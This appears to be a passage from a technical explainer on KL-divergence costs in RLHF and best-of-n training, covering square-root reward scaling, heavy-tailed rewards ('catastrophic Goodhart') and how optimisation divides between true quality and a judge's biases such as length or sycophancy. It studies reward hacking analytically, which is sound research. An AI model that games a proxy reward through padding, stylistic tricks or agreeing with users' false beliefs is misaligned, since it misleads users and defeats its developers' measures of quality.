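Researchers saw the square-root pattern in experiments before anyone had explained it with a proof. In 2022, researchers training chat assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, plotted proxy reward against √K and got roughly straight lines. The lines were also roughly parallel when the same 52-billion-parameter grader scored every model. Some of the smaller models' runs were unstable.

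Their explanation was that the policy had changed only a little. K is zero at the reference policy and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody had optimised the reference policy for that reward. Reward should therefore grow with √K. This argument doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. For the tilt, it gives a gain of about σ√(2K) under almost any distribution, where σ is now the standard deviation. The next term is σγK/3, where γ is the skewness, so a long upper tail bends the curve upward and a long lower tail bends it downward.

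The straight lines don't show that most of training stays within this small-change region, as the researchers inferred, because in the normal case the line is straight at any K. At 10 nats the change is already large, since the policy's responses are, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times as likely as they were before training. The researchers also guessed, more speculatively, that the line might be an upper limit on reward, which is close to what Mroueh later proved for sub-Gaussian scores.

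Gao and colleagues reported a less regular pattern later in 2022. Their proxy scores eventually seemed to grow roughly linearly in √K under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but the curves bent at low K, and a few runs with very small graders or datasets were outliers. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The formulas that fitted their gold rewards underestimated the proxy scores when extrapolated to high K, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly because they were slightly concave.

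With normally distributed scores, the best-of-n curve would be slightly convex instead of concave, since its share of the limit rises from 91% to 95% in the table above. The concavity may be because the graders' scores had thinner upper tails than a normal distribution, or because the formula for K overstated the movement at large n, as it does when answers repeat or tie. Gao and colleagues print an example, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, that is compatible with either explanation. The winning answer's proxy score rose from −0.19 at n = 1 to 0.90 at n = 100, but only to 0.95 at n = 30,000, and the same answer won at n = 100, 300 and 1,000.

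A straight line in √K is also weak evidence that a run is efficient, because the line's slope can be much lower than σ√2. Suppose a reinforcement learning run has gained 1.5σ after 10 nats. The limit at 10 nats is 4.5σ, and the tilt would have reached 1.5σ with only 1.1 nats. Plotting a run's gain against √K and comparing the slope with σ√2 is a quick check on how much of its KL went into raising the score.

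### What the tails change

The gain depends mostly on the standard deviation when K is small, and mostly on the shape of the upper tail when K is large. The table gives the largest possible gain for three distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of scores | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | 4.5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a fixed range | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
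| Normal | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
| Exponential | 1.36 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 12.6 |

A bounded score stops rising once nearly every response is close to the maximum. In the earlier example of a judge that gives half the answers an 8 and half a 9, the gain reaches its maximum of 0.5 points at 0.69 nats. The square-root formula predicts a gain of 1.0 point at 2 nats.

If scores have an exponential tail, which is heavier than a normal one, the gain eventually grows almost in proportion to K. Mroueh's upper limit on the gain for such scores (called sub-gamma) is σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. There is no such limit for heavy-tailed scores, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then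 for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a K below the budget.

Their construction is simple. Shift the scores so that the reference mean is zero, and choose a gain c and a high threshold t. Raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t by scaling up all those responses equally, and scale down all the others to compensate. A share c/t of responses now scores at least t each, which adds about c or more to the mean. Writing T(t) for the reference policy's probability of exceeding t, K is at most about

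(c/t) · ln(1/T(t))

For an exponential tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the KL needed per unit of reward gain approaches a constant as t increases. For a normal tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows like t², so each unit of gain requires more KL at a higher threshold. For a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL needed per unit of gain shrinks toward zero.

As an example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. One response in a thousand then scores above 10, and one in a billion above 1,000. The mean score is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. Now raise the share of responses above the threshold to 10/t:

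| Threshold t | New share above t | Gain (points) | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a 15-point gain would take about 150 nats. The construction also works for language models because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on that response's score. The KL divergence between the two policies therefore equals the divergence between their score distributions.

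Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed and true reward is light-tailed. As K goes to zero, the average of a light-tailed quantity has to return to its value under the reference policy, so true reward ends up no better than before while the proxy reward is enormous. Spot checks may not reveal this. In the third row of the table, someone who read 1,000 responses would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

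The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The last row relies on responses that the reference policy produces once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and best-of-n can select only from the responses it samples. With these scores, best-of-1,000 would gain about 12 points and use 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning might get further, because each step starts from the previous policy, but only if some path of rising scores leads to the extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training.

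They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Its scores on random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was heavy. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. The best string it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a worse one, but nothing in these tests suggests that an ordinary reward model breaks the square-root limit by much. However, rewards based on real-world outcomes can be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

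Capping the score removes the problem, but it also discards real differences between extreme values. A trading agent with capped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. Another option is to change the penalty on divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response 10¹³ times as likely counts as only 30 nats, and the policy in the last row does so in only one response out of 100,000. The Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio instead, which is about 18 nats for that policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 rules out unbounded reward for a broad class of tails, including some that are heavier than exponential.

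### Light-tailed, independent error

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weight goes to zero, provided that the proxy is the sum of true reward and an independent error, both light-tailed, and that true reward has no upper bound. The exponential of a sum is a product, so tilting by the proxy tilts true reward and error separately, each by the same λ. The error also grows and accounts for part of the KL, but it doesn't lower true reward.

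Independence between the error and true reward matters a great deal here, because even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can limit how far selection raises it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with a spread of 1, and the grader makes errors with a spread of 2 on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from middling responses with large positive errors, and true reward stays bounded however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence also explains why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the reward models that Kwa's group tested appeared light-tailed.

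## Working out the KL cost of one feature

A developer can calculate the minimum KL cost of changing a feature, such as length or the use of a stock phrase, before any training. For a given change, the minimum depends only on how often the reference policy already produces each value of the feature for each prompt, so a set of sampled responses is enough. The same calculation works for correctness.

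### The procedure

1. Take prompts from the training set and sample many responses to each from the reference policy, with the temperature and other sampling settings that training will use.
2. Record the feature for every response. It may be a number, such as length in words, or a yes or no, such as whether the answer is correct.
3. For each prompt, find the share p(s) of responses that have each value s.
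4. Choose the distribution w(s) that the new policy should have for that prompt.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions, Σ w(s) · ln[w(s)/p(s)], and average it over prompts.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers to a prompt contain a bulleted list, and the developer wants a list in every answer. The share of answers with a list then rises from 0.25 to 1, so the KL cost is ln(1/0.25) = ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

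For a yes-or-no feature, the target rate determines the whole distribution. For a numerical feature, many distributions have the same average, and the one with the lowest KL is p(s) · exp(θs), rescaled, where p(s) is the feature's original distribution and θ is chosen to give the target average. This is the exponential tilt with the feature in place of the proxy reward, so the same proof shows that no policy can reach that average with a lower KL. For small changes in the average, the KL is close to the normal-score formula, the change squared divided by 2σs².

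If a feature never appears in the sample, sampling gives only a lower bound on its KL cost. For example, if none of 300 responses has the feature, its rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), so making it appear in every response takes at least 4.6 nats and possibly far more. You can compute the probability of a fixed opening phrase directly from the model, without sampling.

### Why no policy can do it for less

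The probability of a response is the probability of its feature value multiplied by the probability of that response among all those with the same value:

p_new(y) = w(s) · p_new(y | s)

p_ref(y) = p(s) · p_ref(y | s)

The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into two parts. Averaging both over the new policy's responses gives

K = Σ w(s) · ln[w(s)/p(s)] + Σ w(s) · K_s

where K_s is the KL divergence between the two policies among responses with feature value s. This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. The token-by-token sum that Amini and colleagues use to estimate K comes from the same rule, with each successive token as the feature.

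K_s is never negative, so K can't be lower than the first term, which is the cost from the procedure. A policy reaches this minimum if it changes how often each value of the feature occurs but keeps the reference policy's proportions among responses with the same value. Multiplying each response's reference probability by w(s)/p(s) gives such a policy.

In the bulleted-list example, suppose there are ten possible answers with lists, all equally likely. A policy that gives all ten equally often has a K of 1.39 nats. A policy that always gives the same one also puts a list in every answer, but its K is higher by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which makes it 3.69 nats.

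The lowest-KL policy for making a feature more common also makes more common whatever tends to occur with it. If longer answers are more often correct, a policy that only reweights toward length becomes more accurate at no extra KL. For two yes-or-no features, the KL cost of giving every answer both depends on how often they occur together. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of answers to a question that the model gets right half the time. If the phrase and correctness are independent, 0.5% of answers have both, and the KL cost is 5.3 nats, the sum of the separate costs. If nine in ten answers with the phrase are correct, 0.9% have both, and the KL cost falls to 4.7 nats, compared with 4.6 for the phrase alone.

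### Why the spread has to be measured within prompts

Pooling the responses to all prompts into one distribution can understate the KL cost of a feature. Suppose the reference policy uses a numbered list in 99% of its answers to how-to questions and in 1% of its answers to everything else, and the prompts are half of each kind. The pooled rate is 50%, so putting a list in every answer appears to require 0.69 nats. It actually requires 0.01 nats for the how-to questions and 4.6 for the others, an average of 2.3. Pooling never overstates the KL cost, because the KL divergence between two averaged distributions is at most the average of the separate divergences.

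The error can be large for length. In *TailSieve*, a paper on scheduling long responses on hardware, Xu, Lv and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts at a series of training checkpoints and divided the variance in length by source. For a 2-billion-parameter model, differences between prompts accounted for 64.8% of the variance and repeated sampling of the same prompt for 26.1%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.8% and 20.3%. The KL cost of a small change is inversely proportional to the variance, so a developer who used the pooled variance would underestimate the KL cost of longer answers by a factor of about four for the first model and five for the second.

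Answers also vary more on some prompts than on others, so the KL depends on whether the developer wants the same change on every prompt or only a change in the average. Suppose length is normally distributed on each prompt, with a standard deviation of 50 words on half the prompts and 150 on the other half. Adding 100 words to every answer requires 2 nats on the first half and 0.22 on the second, or 1.11 on average. Adding 20 words on the first half and 180 on the second raises average length by the same 100 words but requires only 0.40 nats on average. Training with a KL penalty uses the same tilt strength on every prompt, so if a judge rewards length, the extra words should appear mostly where length already varied a lot.

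### Phrases, formats and correct answers

To raise the rate of a yes-or-no feature from p to a costs

K = a · ln(a/p) + (1−a) · ln[(1−a)/(1−p)]

As a approaches 1, this becomes ln(1/p), the rule that earlier gave 4.6 nats for a 1% outcome.

| Share of reference answers with the feature | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | 0.04 | 0.22 |
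| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.2 |

The formula is the same for style and for quality. If the model already answers a question correctly 80% of the time, making it always correct requires 0.22 nats of KL divergence. Making it always use a citation format that appears in one answer in 10,000 requires 9.2 nats. On a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, making it always correct requires 4.6 nats. If half of its answers to that question already open with a compliment, making all of them do so requires 0.69 nats.

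Making a rare feature universal takes a lot of KL divergence, but making it somewhat more common takes little. Raising its rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.004 nats. The KL divergence added by a small further increase is proportional to the difference in log-odds between the current rate and the reference rate, where the log-odds of a rate a are ln[a/(1−a)]. For a feature with a reference rate of 1%, one more percentage point adds about 0.007 nats when the current rate is 2% and about 0.07 when it is 90%.

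When the feature is correctness, the formula gives a lower limit on how far training moved the model. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the original model answered correctly 8.2% of the time over 32 attempts per problem, and the trained versions 25.5% and 44.8%. Those gains require at least 0.13 and 0.48 nats per response. Both figures use accuracy pooled across problems, which can only understate the KL divergence, so they are valid lower limits however the successes were spread. The true minimum is probably higher, because competition problems vary a lot in difficulty. A problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts takes 13.8 nats to solve every time.

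### Length

Doubling the typical length of an answer can require a KL divergence of anywhere from a fraction of a nat to dozens of nats, depending on how much answers to the same prompt already vary in length.

The case with the lowest KL cost is a model that has the same small chance of stopping after every token, so its answer lengths follow a geometric distribution. With a stopping probability of 1 in 200, the average answer has 200 tokens, and halving that probability doubles the average. Multiplying the average length by c has a KL cost of about c − 1 − ln c nats, which is 0.31 for a doubling. Summing over tokens gives the same result, since each token contributes 0.00077 nats and the average answer now has 400 tokens.

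Suppose the logarithm of length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that about two thirds of answers have between 78% and 128% of the median length. Doubling every length adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its logarithm. The KL cost of this shift is 0.69²/(2 × 0.25²), or 3.8 nats. If length itself is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of its mean, doubling the mean shifts it by four standard deviations, and the KL cost is 4²/2, or 8 nats.

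| Distribution of length within a prompt | Reference answers more than twice the typical length | Nats to double typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 14% | 0.31 |
| Log-normal, log-spread 0.25 | 0.3% | 3.8 |
| Normal, spread a quarter of the mean | 0.003% | 8.0 |

The last two distributions have nearly the same relative spread, but doubling the length takes about half as much KL divergence in the log-normal case because the reference policy gives very long answers more often.

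In the log-normal case, "typical" means the median, because a few enormous answers can raise the average length with little KL, just as a few enormous scores can raise an average reward. The same applies to any heavy-tailed feature. With a log-spread of 0.25, making 1% of answers a hundred times as long as the median would roughly double the average length at a KL of 1.7 nats, while leaving the other 99% unchanged. A developer who wants to know how much KL it takes to make answers generally longer should therefore use the median, or the average logarithm of length.

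Published measurements of the spread in response length vary widely. *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) sampled ten responses per prompt from 13 open models on seven datasets. The standard deviation averaged 7% to 45% of the mean, depending on the model and dataset, and tended to be larger for coding tasks. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found a typical deviation from the median of 11.5% to 18.2% of the median. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 14% to 23% of the mean if lengths are normal. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a much larger average standard deviation, 109% of the mean, from 100 responses to each of 1,000 real chat prompts.

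| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Nats to double length, if log-normal | Nats to double length, if normal |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (lowest average, Perez-Ramirez and colleagues) | 49 | 102 |
| 45% (highest average, Perez-Ramirez and colleagues) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 109% (*Scheduling LLM Inference*) | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Some of this variation probably comes from the prompts, the sampling settings, and the number of samples, since ten responses will often miss a rare long one. Faulty responses can also inflate the spread. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues flagged 956 cases in which at least one response reached their 15,000-token cap or lengths varied so much that a response had probably started repeating itself. A developer should inspect such responses before treating them as evidence that long answers require little KL divergence.

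A standard distribution cannot replace the measured one. In *Scheduling LLM Inference*, the exponential distribution, which is the continuous version of the geometric, fitted acceptably for only 10.7% of prompts, and the log-normal for 60.3%. The log-t distribution, which resembles the log-normal but has a heavier tail, fitted best, at 93.1%. The paper's explanation is that the chance of stopping varies between responses. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in structured data will rarely stop before closing it. Some responses therefore run far longer than a constant stopping probability would predict.

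Making answers longer requires little KL divergence on some prompt sets but not on others. Only the measured spread of lengths, including its upper tail, can show which prompt sets these are. The procedure can use the sampled lengths directly, without assuming anything about their distribution.

### Where tuned models differ from their base models

These KL values are minimums, calculated before training. Several research groups have instead taken a finished model and identified which tokens its training changed. They mostly compare it with its base model, which has only been trained to predict text, so the differences include the effects of any fine-tuning done before optimisation against a judge.

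Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and noted where it ranked the tuned model's token. Across 1,000 examples with a Llama-2 chat model, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the first part of "Remember", along with words from refusals and safety warnings. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on.

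Lin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the model's knowledge comes from the base model. If most of the change in probabilities was at stylistic tokens, then style accounted for most of the KL, so the result doesn't imply that style has a low KL cost.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *NUDGING* that base models tend to be unsure at the positions that tuning changes. The base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. At such positions, several continuations already have a fair probability, so the changes that tuning makes there often add less KL. Making a token certain adds 1.6 nats if the base model gives it a 20% chance and 6.9 nats if the chance is 0.1%.

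Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, fit the 2023 findings less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary models of 1.5 billion parameters. The share of positions where the top tokens differed fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose and stayed at around 0.3. The differences were concentrated at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The models also differ in size, which could explain some of the mismatch but probably not most of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family agreed with the large one much more closely throughout.

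Li and colleagues call these words stylistic, but a "wait" that leads the model to check its work may also make the answer more accurate. Meng and colleagues tested how much such small differences affect accuracy. They had the original Qwen model answer the AIME problems, but took the next token from a trained version wherever the two models' predictions diverged strongly. With the more tightly constrained of their two trained models, replacing 38 tokens per answer, or just under 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the same as the trained model. With the other, replacing 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised it to over 44%. Putting about 30 of the original model's tokens into the first trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%.

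Many of the words at these positions were common function words or reasoning terms, and the swapped tokens often looked interchangeable to a human reader. A list of changed words therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has gained in style or in quality. That requires measuring correctness and style in whole responses, as the KL cost procedure does.

### What token ranks can show about KL

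A token that the base model ranks fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%, since at least three others are as likely or more so. If the tuned model chooses it almost every time, that position adds at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence. In a 200-token answer, 5% to 7% of positions is 10 to 14 tokens, so a model that was nearly certain at each of them would add at least 14 to 19 nats. That is a lot for a change to so few tokens, since best-of-n with 60,000 samples reaches a KL divergence of only 10 nats.

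Ranks are a poor measure of KL in other respects too. If training raises the top token's probability from 40% to 95%, its rank stays the same, but the position adds 0.70 nats. Swapping the probabilities of two tokens at 34% and 33% changes their ranks but adds only 0.0003 nats. A policy that halves a small stopping probability can double the length of its answers without changing the top token anywhere. Meng and colleagues found that at positions where the original and trained models' predictions diverged strongly, the two models had the same top token about 30% of the time. A ranking study would have counted those positions as unshifted.

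K can also be large when few positions change. Meng and colleagues found almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for the other, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed many more positions. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats. The KL divergence at a position is always at least twice as large, so each position above their threshold of 0.1 adds at least 0.2 nats to K, and fifty such positions add at least 10 nats.

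Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured both ranks and KL on the same models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of maths problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. The average rank shift was 0.98 with reinforcement learning and 10.6 with supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of about 11. The KL divergences from the base model were, in the same order, 0.084 and 0.372 on maths problems (a ratio of 4.4) and 0.019 and 0.283 on instruction-following prompts (a ratio of 15). Both measures show that the supervised model moved further from the base model, but the rank shift doesn't measure how much further.

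The model trained by reinforcement learning also improved more, so extra KL didn't bring extra improvement in this comparison. Its accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from the base model's 60.4% to 87.8%, which requires a KL of at least 0.18 nats per response. If the reported 0.084 is an average per token, the KL for a 500-token solution is about 42 nats. Some of that may come from changes in length and format, and calculating the minimum from pooled accuracy understates it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the KL wasn't needed for the gain in accuracy.

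## How a KL budget divides between quality and a judge's bias

Optimising a score changes every feature correlated with it, so a policy rarely changes one feature alone. In the quality-plus-bias model, where proxy = q + b·s, some of the KL goes to better answers and some to style. If quality q and style s are uncorrelated, style accounts for a fraction b²σs²/V of both the KL and the gain in proxy reward, where V = σq² + b²σs².

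### The covariance rule

The exponential tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight w = exp(λr)/Z, which averages 1 under the reference policy. The new average of a feature f is the reference average of f·w, so the change is

E_new[f] − E_ref[f] = E_ref[f·w] − E_ref[f]·E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(f, w)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded feature. When λ is small, w is close to 1 + λ(r − mean r), which gives the simpler rule

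change in f ≈ λ · Cov_ref(f, r)

If f and r are jointly normal, the simpler rule is exact for any λ. As λ increases, the average of f always changes at a rate equal to its current covariance with r. Tilting a joint normal distribution moves the averages without changing the covariances, so this rate stays constant.

In the earlier example, five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If they have 150, 250, 200, 300 and 350 words respectively, the covariance between length and score is 90. The rule then predicts that a tilt of 0.5 adds 45 words to the average length, while the exact increase is 42.

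The feature can also be the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the same identity for a second reward that nobody is optimising, and suggest using it to choose between reward models before training. To do this, a developer scores the same reference responses with both the proxy and a trusted measure, weights them by exp(λr), and checks how much the trusted measure rises.

For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of responses, the covariance is p(1−p) times the reward gap, the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of this gap predicts sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored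 higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because they used equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, they could test only the direction of the change, not its size.

A strong tilt can reverse the direction, as Shapira and colleagues point out, because the exponential weight depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose half of the answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 3. The agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.3, and a tilt of 0.5 reduces their share from 50% to 45%. But a tilt of 1 raises their share to 52%, and a tilt of 2, which uses 2.1 nats, raises it to 85%.

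### The share that goes to style

Now apply the rule to the quality-plus-bias model, with q and s normal and uncorrelated. The covariance of q with the proxy is σq², and the covariance of s with the proxy is bσs². A tilt of strength λ therefore raises quality by λσq² and style by λbσs². Each unit of style is worth b points, so the gain in proxy reward is

λσq² + λb²σs² = λV

The KL splits in the same proportions, because the tilt acts on independent features separately and their KL costs add up:

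K = λ²σq²/2 + λ²b²σs²/2 = λ²V/2

Here are two cases, each with a budget of 2 nats:

| | σq = 1, bσs = 0.5 | σq = 0.3, bσs = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Style's share | 20% | 50% |
| Nats used on quality | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Nats used on style | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Points gained through quality | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| Points gained through style | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Quality and style each take a share of the KL budget proportional to the square of their spread in reward points. If style's spread is half of quality's, style takes a fifth of the budget, rather than the third it would take if the shares were proportional to the spreads themselves.

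The same judge can be nearly harmless on one prompt and almost useless on another, depending on how much the responses vary in quality. In the tablecloth example, where one standard deviation was worth 0.3 points for length and 1 point for quality, style accounts for 8% of the KL, and 2 nats improve quality by 1.9 points and add 86 words. If one standard deviation of quality is worth only 0.1 points, style accounts for 90% of the KL, and 2 nats improve quality by 0.06 points and add 285 words.

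Over a set of prompts, the split also depends on the method. Suppose half the prompts are like the first column of the table and half like the second. Under the tilt, which uses more KL on prompts where scores vary more, style supplies 24% of the total gain in proxy reward. Under best-of-n, which uses the same KL on every prompt, style supplies 28%. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, also makes the ideal policy use the same KL on every prompt.

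### Why the optimiser takes both routes

Under the square-root law, a policy improves quality and changes style together from the start, even where quality requires less KL. A proxy gain of Δ requires Δ²/(2σq²) nats through quality alone and Δ²/(2b²σs²) nats through style alone. Both amounts start from zero with zero slope, so the first small gain through either route requires almost no KL.

Take the first case, σq = 1 and bσs = 0.5, and suppose a policy has gained one point through quality alone, at a KL cost of 0.5 nats. Another 0.01 points through quality would add about 0.01 nats. The first 0.01 points through style would add 0.0002. The policy can therefore reduce its KL by giving up a little quality and replacing the lost points with style. This keeps paying until the next point costs the same through both routes:

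(gain through quality)/σq² = (gain through style)/(b²σs²) = λ

At that point the gains through quality and style are in the ratio σq² to b²σs², as the share formula gives. For a one-point gain, the best split is 0.8 points through quality and 0.2 through style.

| Nats to gain one point of proxy reward | σq = 1, bσs = 0.5 | σq = 0.3, bσs = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Through quality alone | 0.5 | 5.6 |
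| Through style alone | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Through both, in the best proportions | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Each route's share of the KL budget is inversely proportional to the KL it would need to produce the same rise in score alone. In the first case style needs four times as much KL as quality, so it gets a quarter as much of the budget. If a style needs more KL, its share shrinks, but it reaches zero only if the judge stops rewarding the style or the style no longer varies under the reference policy. When a judge has several independent biases, the budget is divided among all of them and quality in the same way, so removing one bias leaves more for the others as well as for quality.

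The loss in true reward is smaller than style's share suggests. At a given K, quality rises by

σq√(2K) · σq/√V

The first factor is the quality gain that a perfect judge would produce at the same KL. The second is the correlation between quality and the proxy, which equals the square root of quality's share. The policy therefore gets 89% of that gain when style's share is 20%, and 71% when it is 50%.

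### When style brings quality with it

So far q and s have been uncorrelated, but longer answers are often more complete and padded ones are often worse. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and style among the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The covariance rule gives

change in quality = λ(σq² + ρ·b·σq·σs)

and V becomes σq² + b²σs² + 2ρ·b·σq·σs. The second term in the change is the quality that comes along because the judge rewards style. For the case with σq = bσs = 0.3 and a budget of 2 nats:

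| Correlation ρ | Quality gained (points) | Style change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.7 |

A positive correlation increases both columns, so a large rise in length is not by itself evidence that the judge's bias has harmed quality. The KL also cannot be divided between the two features, because a policy that reweights toward style improves quality without using any more KL.

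A judge that scored only style would still raise quality by ρσq√(2K) if b and ρ were both positive. With ρ = 0.5, it would achieve half the improvement of a perfect judge. When the judge scores both quality and style, quality falls from the start of optimisation if ρ is below −σq/(bσs). This requires a strong negative correlation and a style spread worth more points than the quality spread. With σq = 0.3, bσs = 0.6 and ρ = −0.6, using 2 nats lowers quality by 0.07 points, so the developer would do better not to optimise.

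The reason for the correlation matters in training. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Best-of-n can't easily produce such answers while the correlation holds, because it only chooses among answers the reference policy already writes, and the long ones are mostly informative. Reinforcement learning can produce them by teaching the model to pad, even if this takes more KL than necessary.

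Like the spreads, the correlation must be calculated from responses to the same prompt. If hard questions get longer answers and lower marks, length and marks can be negatively correlated across all the responses even when the longer answer to each question is usually the better one.

### Best-of-n, and selection on signal plus noise

Best-of-n follows the same rule with a different weight. A response of rank u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so the change in any feature is n·Cov_ref(f, u^(n−1)), as Shapira and colleagues show for continuous scores. If the feature and the proxy are jointly normal, this becomes

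change in f = e_n · Cov_ref(f, r)/√V

where e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 16, e_n is 1.77. In the case with σq = 1 and bσs = 0.5, the winner of best-of-16 scores 1.98 points above average, of which 1.58 come from quality and 0.40 from style. The split is again 80% to 20%.

The two methods agree because both select only on the score. Among responses with a given proxy score r, average quality is

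mean quality + (r − mean r) · σq²/V

Any method that changes only how often each score occurs does not change this line. In the same example, a response that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality 2.4 points above average, whichever of these methods selected it.

Gao and colleagues derived this formula for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. It is exact if both are normal, and approximately right if the gold reward is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. They interpret it as optimisation dividing between the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. A stylistic bias unrelated to quality counts as noise here. They also suggest estimating the effect from their fitted curves, as the difference between the slope of the proxy reward against √K and the initial slope of the gold reward.

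The formula treats noise as a fixed property of each response, like a reward model's error on a particular sentence. An AI judge may also give the same answer a different score each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that repeated scores from Claude Opus 4.1 for the same short story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Because reinforcement learning maximises the average score, this noise doesn't change its ideal policy, but it does lead best-of-n to pick worse answers. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise but not a bias that appears in every grading.

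### Spread and correlation in success conditioning

Many developers improve a model by keeping only its successful responses and training it to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what happens when the test for success is only a proxy. Treating the whole response as a single choice, his result is

(true gain using the proxy)/(true gain using the true objective) = (relative spread of proxy)/(relative spread of true objective) × correlation

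The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The true objective here is a reward between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that each response counts as a success.

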